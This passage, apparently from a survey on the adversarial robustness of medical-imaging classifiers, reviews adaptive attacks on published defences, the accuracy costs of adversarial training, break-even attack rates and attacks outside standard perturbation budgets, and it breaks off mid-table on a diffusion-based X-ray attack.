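AutoAttack then became a common standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it for a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations, which *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack tests them reliably. For other models, it flags AutoAttack results that look unreliable and records any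 lower accuracy that another attack achieves. The additional attacks lowered robust accuracy by no more than 0.06 points for the three best CIFAR-10 models shown in the paper, so AutoAttack seems to work well on ordinary networks with adversarial training. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also automates the choice of attacks.

Automated attacks have limits, though. Tramèr and colleagues compared their own attacks with AutoAttack on four of the thirteen defences they tested. AutoAttack only partially broke two that they had broken completely. They also point out that AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to a defence that detects adversarial examples, since the attacker must get past the detector as well as change the diagnosis. Many of the defences proposed for medical images rely on such detection.

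AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, cannot be run in full on a diagnostic model that only chooses between disease and no disease. Its second loss uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores, which such a model doesn't have. Testers have to replace or omit the attacks that use this loss, so a paper that reports AutoAttack results for a two-class model should list the attacks used.

### Five medical defences under adaptive attack

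Levy and colleagues brought adaptive testing to medical imaging. They rebuilt five defences from papers at established conferences on computer vision and medical imaging, and repeated the attacks in those papers to check that the rebuilt defences gave similar results. They then designed a new attack for each defence, keeping the same limit on perturbation size.

Two of the five defences are detectors. The first, the Gaussian feature detector, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the values that clean images produce in the network's last hidden layer, and flags any image whose values are unusual. The second fits a separate set of distributions for each diagnosis and adds adversarial training. The ensemble averages the predictions of several networks and also trains on adversarial examples. The denoiser is a component inside the classifier that learns to remove noise. The last defence adds layers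 of radial basis functions, whose output depends on how close the input is to learned reference points.

Higher scores in the table are better for the defender. Most rows give accuracy in per cent. The brain MRI and skin-lesion rows are for segmentation, where the model outlines a diseased region. They give the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one.

| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
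|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian feature detector | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Radial basis functions | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| Radial basis functions | Brain MRI | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| Radial basis functions | Skin lesions | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |
| Training plus detection | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
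| Training plus detection | Retinal scans | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

The Gaussian feature detector gives the clearest result. Levy and colleagues included the detector in the attacker's loss, so the attack searched for images that both changed the diagnosis and produced ordinary-looking values in the last hidden layer. The detector's exact formula made this search unstable, so they replaced it with a simpler measure of distance from the centre of the clean images' values. The resulting images still fooled the original detector. Its score fell from 90.4 to 4, which shows that it protected against little more than attackers who did not know about it.

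The denoiser failed against attackers without access to the model's parameters, the only kind its developers had claimed it would protect against. Levy and colleagues used a transfer attack, in which they altered images using substitute models with the same defence and then tried them on the real model. The real model's accuracy was 3%. However, they selected the most effective altered images before this test. If that selection left out images on which the attack had failed, the 3% figure overstates the attack's success.

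The results for radial basis functions are harder to interpret. On chest X-rays, the original attack did more damage with the defence than without it. On skin lesions, the defended model scored 83.3 under attack, compared with 77.6 on clean images. The attack had failed to lower the model's score, so the original skin-lesion result was poor evidence of robustness even before anyone tried an adaptive attack.

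Levy and colleagues also changed the networks in two of the defences they rebuilt. They used ResNet20, a small standard network, for the ensemble because its original design performed poorly on the available CT images. They used ResNet34 for the radial basis defence because the original network did badly on clean images and they could not obtain its developers' code. The results therefore test the idea behind each defence, but they don't show exactly how the published models would have performed.

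The scores for training plus detection also need care, because Levy and colleagues calculated them as 100 minus a risk score devised by the defence's developers, not as ordinary accuracies. The risk score counts misdiagnosed images, attacked images that escape detection and change the diagnosis, and clean images that the detector wrongly rejects.

### What this says about adversarial training

Levy and colleagues note that both the ensemble and the training-plus-detection defence included adversarial training. They correctly take the ensemble's collapse as evidence that such training does not guarantee security, but whether it is also evidence against PGD-based training depends on how these models were trained.

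Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) introduced the defence that combines training with detection in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*. They used one-step FGSM with perturbations between 0.001 and 0.003 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter to three quarters of one grey level out of 255. Half of each training batch was clean images. They had 4,000 labelled retinal scans, plus 1,000 unlabelled ones for which the model supplied its own provisional diagnoses.

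In their own tests, the resulting protection was narrow. Under ten steps of PGD, with the detector switched off, the model classified 86.4% of images correctly at a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255) but only 17.5% at 0.01 (about 2.6/255). Causing this drop required no knowledge of the defence. At the larger budget, adding the detector cut the risk score from 0.912 to 0.450. Levy and colleagues measured a similar 0.479 when they repeated the original attack on retinal scans, which suggests that they used the larger budget, where the training had already largely failed. Their adaptive attack raised the risk to 0.859, removing most of the protection that the detector had added.

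Levy and colleagues do not say which attack or budget they used to train the ensemble. They reduced its accuracy to zero with a one-step attack, averaging the FGSM perturbations computed for each network. A model that resists PGD within some budget should resist a one-step attack within the same budget at least as well. The rebuilt ensemble therefore had no useful resistance at the budget tested, whatever its training included.

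So neither defence was a fair test of the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains against multi-step PGD at the full budget the model is meant to resist. The experiments show that light adversarial training, added to another defence, can fail completely. They do not show how much robust accuracy PGD-based training would keep on the same images, or how detectors based on attribution methods would perform, since none of the five used such methods. Levy and colleagues recommend securing hospital networks and using digital signatures to show whether anyone has altered an image.

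### A recent detector without an adaptive test

Some developers of medical defences still leave out the adaptive test. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a detector that needs no extra training. It adds a little random noise to an image, runs the model again and flags the image as attacked if the predicted probability changes by more than a set threshold. The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes on clean images. To reduce the effect of outliers, the researchers repeated the noise eight times and took the median.

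A detector for attacked images was tested with three networks on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using FGSM, PGD and two other standard attacks. Across the 36 combinations of network, image type and attack, it caught 94.8% of attacked images on average, with a range of 81.7% to 99.8%. It wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images on average, so a hospital that checked 1,000 unaltered images a day would get about 30 false alarms.

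Several choices made the test easier. The researchers tried five levels of noise and reported results for the best. They also left out images the model had already misclassified and images on which the attack had failed. Excluding failed attacks is partly justified, because an attack that does not change the diagnosis does little harm. When a separate analysis of one chest X-ray model included these cases, detection was 86.1%, compared with an average of 99.1% for that model in the main results.

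A more serious problem is that each iterative attack stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, which left the image just past the decision boundary. Such images are easy to detect for two reasons. A small disturbance can push them back to the correct side, and the formula that converts a score into a probability is steepest at the boundary. If noise lowers the score by 1, an image with a score of 0.1 goes from a probability of 52% to 29%, while an image with a score of 4 goes only from 98% to 95%. A detector that looks for large changes in probability will flag the first image and may well miss the second.

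A real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. The PGD attacks by Finlayson and colleagues made models fully confident in wrong answers. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues also found that a detector based on distances between neighbouring images missed high-confidence adversarial examples, even when the attacker did not know the detector existed.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that noise destroys an adversarial perturbation while barely affecting the image. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to an FGSM perturbation of size 0.01 and found that little of the perturbation's pattern remained visible. But noise that is larger than a perturbation can still change the model's score much less, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. If a network were linear and equally sensitive to all 150,528 values in a colour image, an FGSM perturbation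 of 0.01 would shift the score about 130 times as much as typical noise of 0.03. Real networks are not linear, which is partly why noise can undo some attacks.

Earlier research gives a closer comparison. Two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke were detectors that relied on an image's response to noise. One of them measured how far the model's margin fell when noise was added:

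$$D(x)=m(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[m(x+\eta)\big].$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of another class, and $\eta$ is the noise. An ordinary PGD attack makes $m(x)$ abnormally large, so $D(x)$ is large. An attack that seeks the smallest perturbation leaves $m(x)$ small, but noise often returns the image to its correct class, which makes the second term negative and $D(x)$ large again. Both attacks are therefore easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for altered images whose scores resembled those of ordinary images, with and without noise. The detector's developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. Under the new attack, the classifier was wrong every time and the detection rate was 0%. The other noise-based detector, which also checked how close an image was to the decision boundary, fell to 0% detection too.

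Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat a rival detector they compare with their own. They say that an attack on their own method that survives noise is difficult to create, and their conclusion refers to the "inability to craft an adaptive attack", but they report no attempt to craft one. A test was feasible, because methods for making attacks survive random changes had existed for years. Results from everyday photographs do not prove that their detector would fail on X-rays, particularly as its statistic differs from the ones that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. The 94.8% figure is evidence of protection against standard attacks that stop at the decision boundary, but the detector's performance against an informed attacker is unknown.

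## What adversarial training gains and costs on medical images

The experiments of Levy and colleagues were not a fair test of PGD-based adversarial training. Mouton and colleagues provide the most direct recent measurement of what the full method does on medical images. For each of five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images, they trained an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same network. They trained the adversarial version using TRADES with $\beta=5$ and ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, then tested it with AutoAttack at the same budget.

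Under attack, the ordinary models got almost every image wrong. The adversarially trained models did much better, as the table of balanced accuracies shows.

| Task | Images | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal OCT scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
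| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy fell 12.5 points on PathMNIST, from the ordinary model's 88.55%, and 10.3 points on OctMNIST, from 82.90%. Across the five tasks, the loss ranged from about 2 to 12 points. Some of the loss may come from less tuning. Because adversarial training is slow, the researchers tried as few as 12 combinations of settings for some tasks, compared with 32 for each ordinary model.

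The last two rows look better than they are because both tasks have only two classes. A model that gave the same answer for every image would have a balanced accuracy of 50% under any attack, and the breast ultrasound model scores less than 15 points above that. PathMNIST has nine classes, so the same constant answer would score 11%, which makes 57.45% a much stronger result. AutoAttack also cannot run in full on a two-class model, which is another reason to give the first three rows more weight.

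### Accuracy on corrupted images

Mouton and colleagues also tested the models on MedMNIST-C, a version of the same test images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, altered contrast and JPEG compression. These corruptions are not designed to fool a model, and the models had not been trained on them. Averaged over the corruptions, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on PathMNIST and from 27.72% to 60.90% on OctMNIST. The OctMNIST model without adversarial training was barely better than guessing, which gives 25% with four classes. The adversarially trained PathMNIST model still scored 30 percentage points lower than it did on unaltered images.

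The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, where the adversarially trained model was not the best on corrupted images and a model trained only on nonrobust features did well. Those features must have survived noise and blur even though a small adversarial perturbation reverses them. Resistance to attack and resistance to corruption are therefore separate properties, although they went together on the other four tasks.

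These results may not carry over to a hospital. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, a size that loses much of the fine detail in an X-ray or tissue slide. All the models used one architecture, a convolutional network called WRN-16-8, and started from random parameters rather than from ImageNet pre-training. The corruptions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues say that it would be useful to test the models on images from independent sources too. They also note that training the ordinary models on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap. A developer worried about blur and noise but not about attackers could then get the same benefit with much less computation.

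### The break-even rate of attack

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose an attacker alters a share $p$ of the tissue slides, picked at random, and every error is equally costly. Treating balanced accuracy as the share of correct answers, the ordinary model is right on $88.55(1-p)$ per cent of all slides, because it gets the attacked ones wrong. The adversarially trained model is right on $76.08(1-p)+57.45p$ per cent. The two are equal when

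$$p=\frac{12.47}{12.47+57.45}\approx 0.18 .$$

The adversarially trained model would be right more often overall only if more than about 18% of slides were adversarial. This threshold is the accuracy lost on unaltered images divided by the sum of that loss and the accuracy gained on attacked images. In a batch of 1,000 slides with 178 attacked, each model would classify about 728 correctly.

The break-even rate is about 15% for OctMNIST and would be about 3% for a task at the low end of the range, with a loss of 2 points. An intruder who altered a whole archive could exceed any of these rates, but a doctor who altered a few images a month for profit would stay far below 18%.

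Two assumptions in this calculation favour the adversarially trained model. The first is that every attacker is as capable as AutoAttack with full access to the parameters. Many transfer attacks would fail against the ordinary model, which would raise the break-even rate. The second is that every attack stays within 4/255. Larger perturbations would do more damage to the adversarially trained model than the table shows.

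The same calculation works for corrupted images. If nobody attacked, but some images had corruptions like those in MedMNIST-C, the adversarially trained model would perform better overall once about 37% of PathMNIST images or 24% of OctMNIST images were corrupted. A clinic with an old scanner might reach those rates, which would give it a reason other than security to use adversarial training. But it isn't clear that this would be better than buying a new scanner or training on corrupted images.

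### Unequal costs and chosen targets

A missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. This difference can strengthen or weaken the case for adversarial training, depending on whether the training adds mostly missed cancers or false alarms on unaltered images.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 images show the disease. When the images are unaltered, an ordinary model correctly classifies 90% of the diseased ones and 90% of the healthy ones, so it misses 10 cases and raises 90 false alarms. It misclassifies every attacked image. An adversarially trained model correctly classifies 60% of attacked images in both the diseased and healthy groups, but on unaltered images its accuracy is ten percentage points lower than the ordinary model's in one of the groups. The table gives the share of images that would have to be attacked for the two models to perform equally well.

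| Group with the ten-point loss | All errors equal | A miss costs ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased (10 more misses) | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Healthy (90 more false alarms) | 13.0% | 7.3% |

If the model misses more disease, giving misses more weight raises the break-even rate, because the extra misses happen every day and attacks on the hospital are rare. If the model raises more false alarms, the extra weight lowers the rate. Balanced accuracy averages over the classes, so it doesn't show which kind of error increased. In the earlier worked example, the adversarially trained model missed a patient with faint signs of disease. If that is typical, the first row applies, and a developer should check sensitivity on early or faint disease before accepting a loss that looks small on average.

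Attackers also choose their cases, which can raise or lower the attack rate at which adversarial training breaks even. An attacker with a copy of the model can try the attack in advance and use only images on which it works. On PathMNIST, AutoAttack cut the adversarially trained model's accuracy from 76.08% to 57.45%, so it worked on about 19% of all images. Until the attacker has used those up, each attack harms both models equally, and the adversarially trained model stays at least 12 points behind the ordinary one. It would catch up only when attacks reached about 31% of all images. But attackers are also likely to pick cases where an error does a lot of damage or earns a lot of money. If an error on an attacked image counted ten times as much as an ordinary error, and the attacker could not select images on which the attack works, the break-even rate would drop from 18% to about 2%.

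The 18% figure is a reference point, and I would expect it to change under a real threat model. It does show that a robust accuracy of 57%, compared with nearly zero, is not enough to justify the method. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images applies to every patient, so even a small loss can outweigh a large gain on attacked images.

### Can separate normalisation layers avoid the loss?

Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 CT image patches of lung tumours. When the adversarially trained models had one set of normalisation layers, their AUC dropped significantly on the two smaller datasets and by less on the X-rays. With dual batch normalisation, their AUC did not differ significantly from that of ordinary models. Han and colleagues concluded that adversarial training need not reduce performance if developers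 use dual batch normalisation and have enough data.

They also retrained the X-ray models on 1% and 10% of the images. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax, the model with one set of layers did about as well with 10% of the data as with all of it, while the model with two sets kept improving with more data. For pneumonia, which only 2.4% of the X-rays showed, the adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable than the ordinary one.

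Han and colleagues found no significant difference, but their main X-ray test could easily have missed a loss of a few points. It had 202 images, and they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. In their second test, on 22,433 X-rays from a different institution, the model with two sets of layers was slightly worse than the ordinary model at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. The finding of no significant difference also applies only when the model uses its layers for clean images.

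Other studies have questioned both the explanation and the benefit. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) disputes Xie and Yuille's claim that clean and attacked images come from two different domains, finds a flaw in the visualisation behind it, and proposes that the model is learning two tasks instead. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), some of whom also worked on the X-ray study, tried the technique on slides of kidney cancer. Their model with two sets of layers had an AUC of 0.946 on unaltered images, against 0.954 for plain adversarial training, and it resisted attack no better.

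Han and colleagues also had six radiologists rate how well saliency maps pointed to the disease, from 0 (no connection) to 5 (clear and unambiguous), using 100 images of each type. The table gives the mean ratings.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set of layers | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

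Training on images with random noise did not have the same effect. One radiologist rated the maps from the noise-trained X-ray models 1.14 and 1.35 on average, and those from the adversarially trained model 2.14. The improvement is large, but the earlier maps were almost useless. On the rating scale, 2 means a doubtful connection and 3 a definite but partial one, so even the best maps fell short of "definite" on average. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps make diagnosis more accurate.

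### A small loss against a weak attack

A more recent claim that robustness does not reduce performance comes from Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026). In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, they studied a network that judges the quality of CT images by looking for faint objects in scans of a phantom, a plastic block that stands in for a patient. Hospitals could use such a model to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image. The study used 30,000 images that people had scored from 0 (no object) to 3 (object certainly present), marking the object's position.

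The researchers computed new adversarial examples throughout training and gave clean and attacked images equal weight. In an early trial, they retrained the model on adversarial examples made beforehand, but this did not make it more robust. They tested the final model with FGSM and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 52% of images before adversarial training and 7% after it. The model's ability to detect and locate the objects did not change significantly.

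The Carlini–Wagner attack's 52% success rate against the undefended model is a reason for doubt, because the attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change and should fool an undefended network nearly every time. One-step FGSM did better, with up to 75% success. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns as warning signs. One possible cause is that the model gives a single confidence score, which the researchers had to convert into four classes for the attack. If the attack already worked poorly against the undefended model, its failure against the trained one is weak evidence that few adversarial examples remain. Balli and colleagues did not report results for PGD or AutoAttack. Against FGSM, the trained model gave almost no wrong answers at budgets up to 0.01 on the model's brightness scale, but the attack succeeded about 60% of the time at 0.1.

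Even if stronger attacks confirmed the result, it might not carry over to patients. Finding a cylinder in a plastic block is simpler than finding a tumour in a patient, so there may be few useful nonrobust features for adversarial training to remove.

### Earlier results on cancer images

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, trained networks to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. All three networks started from VGG16, a standard network pre-trained on other images. For adversarial training, they attacked half of each batch with PGD. The table gives accuracy with a PGD budget of 0.002, which is about half a grey level out of 255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

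| Images | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.41% | 26.92% | 67.72% |
| Mammogram | 76.43% | 27.68% | 63.39% |
| MRI | 93.64% | 24.32% | 87.20% |

Joel and colleagues report large gains, but their perturbation budget was about an eighth of the one Mouton and colleagues used, and protection weakened as the perturbations grew. They state gains of 42.9 points for CT and 73.2 for MRI, but the pairs of figures they give differ by 40.8 and 62.9, so the stated gains may belong to another budget. These figures also don't include accuracy on unaltered images after adversarial training, which is needed to calculate a break-even rate. Joel and colleagues warn that training with too large a budget stopped the model from learning and made it perform poorly on both clean and attacked images.

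Joel and colleagues also removed the 20% of test images that needed the smallest perturbation to change the answer. The ordinary model's accuracy on the rest rose to 81.31% for CT, 80.13% for mammograms and 98.82% for MRI, which implies that it had been right on only about 52%, 62% and 73% of the removed images. The model therefore misreads the images that are easiest to attack more often than the rest, even without an attack. Joel and colleagues suggest sending these images to a radiologist, which would remove some of the best targets for an attacker who can choose cases, without reducing accuracy on the others.

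### The choice of network

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. They trained both to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients and two types of stomach cancer on slides from 191 patients, then tested them on slides from other hospitals. The table gives the AUC for kidney cancer, with PGD at a budget of 0.0015.

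| Network | Training | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.429 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial | 0.938 | 0.906 |

Without any defence, the transformer resisted the attack far better than the ResNet. After adversarial training, the ResNet resisted it better, and the transformer had also lost more performance on unaltered slides. On stomach cancer, adversarial training raised the ResNet's AUC under attack from 0.000 to 0.595 and lowered its AUC on unaltered slides from 0.782 to 0.754. On this task, though, the adversarially trained transformer did better under attack, with an AUC of 0.657.

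Adversarial training could also protect similar networks to very different degrees. AutoAttack succeeded against the original ResNet-50 on 49% of kidney image tiles after ordinary training and 7% after adversarial training. For BiT, a ResNet-50 variant pretrained on more data, the rate fell only from 57% to 42%.

These budgets were tiny. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.0015 is less than half a grey level, so an ordinary image file that stores whole grey levels would round the change away. An attacker would have to alter the values inside the software after it had read the file. At a budget of 0.1, about 25/255, adversarial training gave no consistent protection. The attacks also appear to have worked poorly at that size. PGD fooled the undefended ResNet on 50% of tiles at 0.0015, so it should have succeeded almost every time at a budget 67 times as large, but it did so on only 64%. The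 transformer's advantage may be real at small budgets, but these tests do not establish that it is robust in general.

Network size also affects robustness. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested Ma and colleagues' suspicion that networks built for ImageNet are too large for medical tasks. With ordinary training, a five-layer network kept 88.4% accuracy on chest X-rays under PGD at 1/255, while ResNet-50 kept 0.8%, though the two were about equally accurate on unaltered images. This supports the suspicion, but the researchers tested only FGSM and PGD attacks, so gradient masking in the small network remains possible.

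They then applied adversarial training to four ResNets of different depths. On chest X-rays, with a training budget of 3/255, all four lost accuracy on unaltered images:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 97.43% | 94.01% | 3.4 points |
| ResNet-20 | 97.46% | 88.27% | 9.2 points |
| ResNet-32 | 97.41% | 84.92% | 12.5 points |
| ResNet-50 | 96.90% | 89.90% | 7.0 points |

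ResNet-8 was also the most robust of the four on X-rays, with 82.1% accuracy under PGD at 10/255. That is surprisingly high for an attack more than three times the perturbation size used in training, and it should be confirmed with a stronger attack. On retinal OCT scans, ResNet-50 was the best of the four both with and without an attack. Clean accuracy also fell on the OCT scans and on skin images, but the paper reports identical accuracies for the ordinarily trained ResNets on these two datasets. One set is probably a copying error, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

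### Why the studies disagree

Four of the studies report both a training budget and a result on unaltered images. Ordering them by budget shows that their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

| Study | Training budget | Change on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 4/255 | 2 to 12 points of balanced accuracy lost |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, chest X-rays | 3/255 | 3 to 12 points of accuracy lost |
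| Han and colleagues, two sets of layers | 1.3/255 | No significant change in AUC |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | 0.4/255 | 0.006 to 0.031 of AUC lost |

A larger budget reduces the model's use of nonrobust features, so the theory predicts a larger loss of clean accuracy. Within single tasks, Mouton and colleagues found that raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 reduced clean accuracy slightly further. The studies with small losses therefore do not show that robustness at 4/255 would reduce accuracy only slightly.

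The loss on chest X-rays varied almost fourfold between networks trained at the same budget, so the budget cannot be the whole explanation. Starting parameters may also matter, since the two studies with the largest losses trained from random parameters, while Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used pre-trained networks. The choice of measure probably matters less, because Mouton and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they used AUC.

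Han and colleagues attribute the loss to limited data and a single set of normalisation layers. Their experiments support this for X-rays, but a shortage of data does not explain the results of Mouton and colleagues, whose largest loss was on PathMNIST, one of their larger datasets. The effect of image size is harder to judge, because an attacker with the same budget of 4/255 can change 64 times as many pixels in a 256 by 256 X-ray as in a MedMNIST image of 1,024 pixels. The loss at full resolution could be larger or smaller, and a developer can find out only by measuring it on the intended images, with the intended network and at the budget specified in the threat model.

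## Image changes that adversarial training does not cover

Nearly all the robust accuracies reported so far were measured against attacks that change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Researchers use this limit because it is easy to state and enforce, and adversarial training usually includes only changes within it. However, an attacker or a badly adjusted X-ray machine can change pixels by more than this amount.

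### Why a budget leaves gaps

The linear model described earlier shows why a model that resists attacks at one budget may not resist them at a larger one. Adversarial training kept a feature only if the feature added more to the margin than the attacker could subtract. If a feature adds 0.02 to the margin per unit of weight, training keeps it at a budget of 4/255, where the attacker can subtract only 0.0157. At 8/255 the attacker can subtract 0.0314, and the same feature then favours the wrong diagnosis. Deep networks can fail just as abruptly. Li, Pan and Zhu's retinal model lost most of its accuracy under attack when the budget doubled.

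The way of measuring a change matters too. The usual budget limits the largest change to any pixel, known as the $L_\infty$ distance. A common alternative is the $L_2$ distance, which adds up the changes across the whole image:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}.$$

An $L_2$ budget of 1 and a budget of 4/255 per pixel value each allow changes that the other does not. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with the $L_2$ budget could change 100 pixel values by 0.1 each, which is about 25 grey levels and six times the per-value limit. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 stays within the per-value limit but gives an $L_2$ distance of about 6.

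Rotations and brightness changes that a radiologist would hardly notice can exceed the per-pixel budget. Rotating a 224-pixel-wide image by 2 degrees moves the pixels at the middle of each side by about 4 pixels. Where a bright rib borders dark lung, this can change a pixel's value by 100 levels or more. Brightening part of an X-ray by 10% changes a pixel with a value of 200 by 20 levels, five times what a budget of 4/255 allows.

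Developers can set a budget in degrees instead. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, use a form of randomised smoothing that runs the model on many copies of an image, each rotated by a random angle of up to $\sigma$ in either direction. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no rotation smaller than

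$$R=\sigma\,(p_A-p_B)$$

can change the answer. With $\sigma=10$ degrees and probabilities of 95% and 5%, the guarantee covers rotations of up to 9 degrees. It does not cover a change in brightness or an added pattern, so the developer still has to decide in advance which changes to protect against.

### Unforeseen attacks

An unforeseen attack is one that the developers did not use in training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) notes that researchers disagree about whether it must also be stronger than the training attacks. The paper traces the term to *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), in which Kang, Sun and colleagues built a test for ImageNet models that included artificial snow and fog and distortions based on JPEG compression. They found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

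*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) reproduces a comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues on everyday photographs. The spatial attack in the last column moves parts of the image slightly instead of changing brightness values directly. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Trained against | Unaltered | $L_\infty$ attack | $L_2$ attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
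| $L_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| $L_2$ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| All three | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 |

Protection carried over partly between the two pixel-based attacks, but hardly at all between those and the spatial attack. Training against all three gave some resistance to each, but much less than training against that attack alone did. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) calls simple combinations of different distance measures useless. That seems too harsh given the last row, although a developer who expected only $L_\infty$ attacks would lose almost half the protection by training against all three.

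Training against a distance that reflects how people see images is more promising. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* reports that this approach helps models resist $L_\infty$, $L_2$, recolouring and spatial attacks. But a distance that matches human vision on everyday photographs may not suit medical images, where a faint local change can be a sign of disease.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran the most direct test on medical images of whether adversarial training protects a model against a different type of attack. They trained kidney-cancer models against PGD, which adds a pattern to an image, and also attacked them with AdvDrop, which removes fine detail. At the middle of three attack strengths, AdvDrop succeeded on more image tiles with adversarial training than without it for the ResNet (75.8% versus 67.6%) and the vision transformer (63.8% versus 45.1%). It succeeded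 on fewer only for BiT, the ResNet variant with more pretraining (50.2% versus 68.4%). The researchers concluded that adversarial training requires precise knowledge of the attack the model will face.

The exact rates are uncertain. AdvDrop became less successful against the ordinary ResNet as its limit rose, which suggests that the attack was not working at full strength. A better attack might narrow the gap between the ordinary and adversarially trained models, but it could only make the trained models look less robust.

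Smooth brightness changes are a more natural threat in radiology, because uneven radiation can leave a bias field, a gradual variation in brightness across the image. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, multiplied chest X-rays by an artificial bias field and adjusted its shape to fool pneumonia models, within constraints that kept it smooth. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the bias field attack succeeded on 34% to 39% of images, whereas most iterative noise attacks succeeded on all of them. When the researchers tested the altered images on a different network, the bias field attack succeeded on 6% to 20% and the noise attacks on less than 3%.

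The noise attacks transferred far less well in this study than in other medical studies, so the comparison may overstate the bias field's advantage. Tian and colleagues showed that a smooth, realistic change can mislead a diagnostic image model, but they attacked only models without adversarial training, so their results don't show whether adversarial training against noise would help.

### X-rays altered by an image generator

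A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, and a text prompt can guide this process. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026), Pal, Narayanan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a widely available diffusion model, to make near-copies of chest X-rays. Their attack adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt until the diagnostic model misclassifies the copy, without changing either model. It does not limit how much each pixel can change, but it favours copies that look similar to the original.

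The researchers tested three standard networks on detecting atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and on labelling 15 categories at once. The table gives the AUC, which the paper calls AUROC.

| Task | Network | Unaltered | PGD | Diffusion attack |
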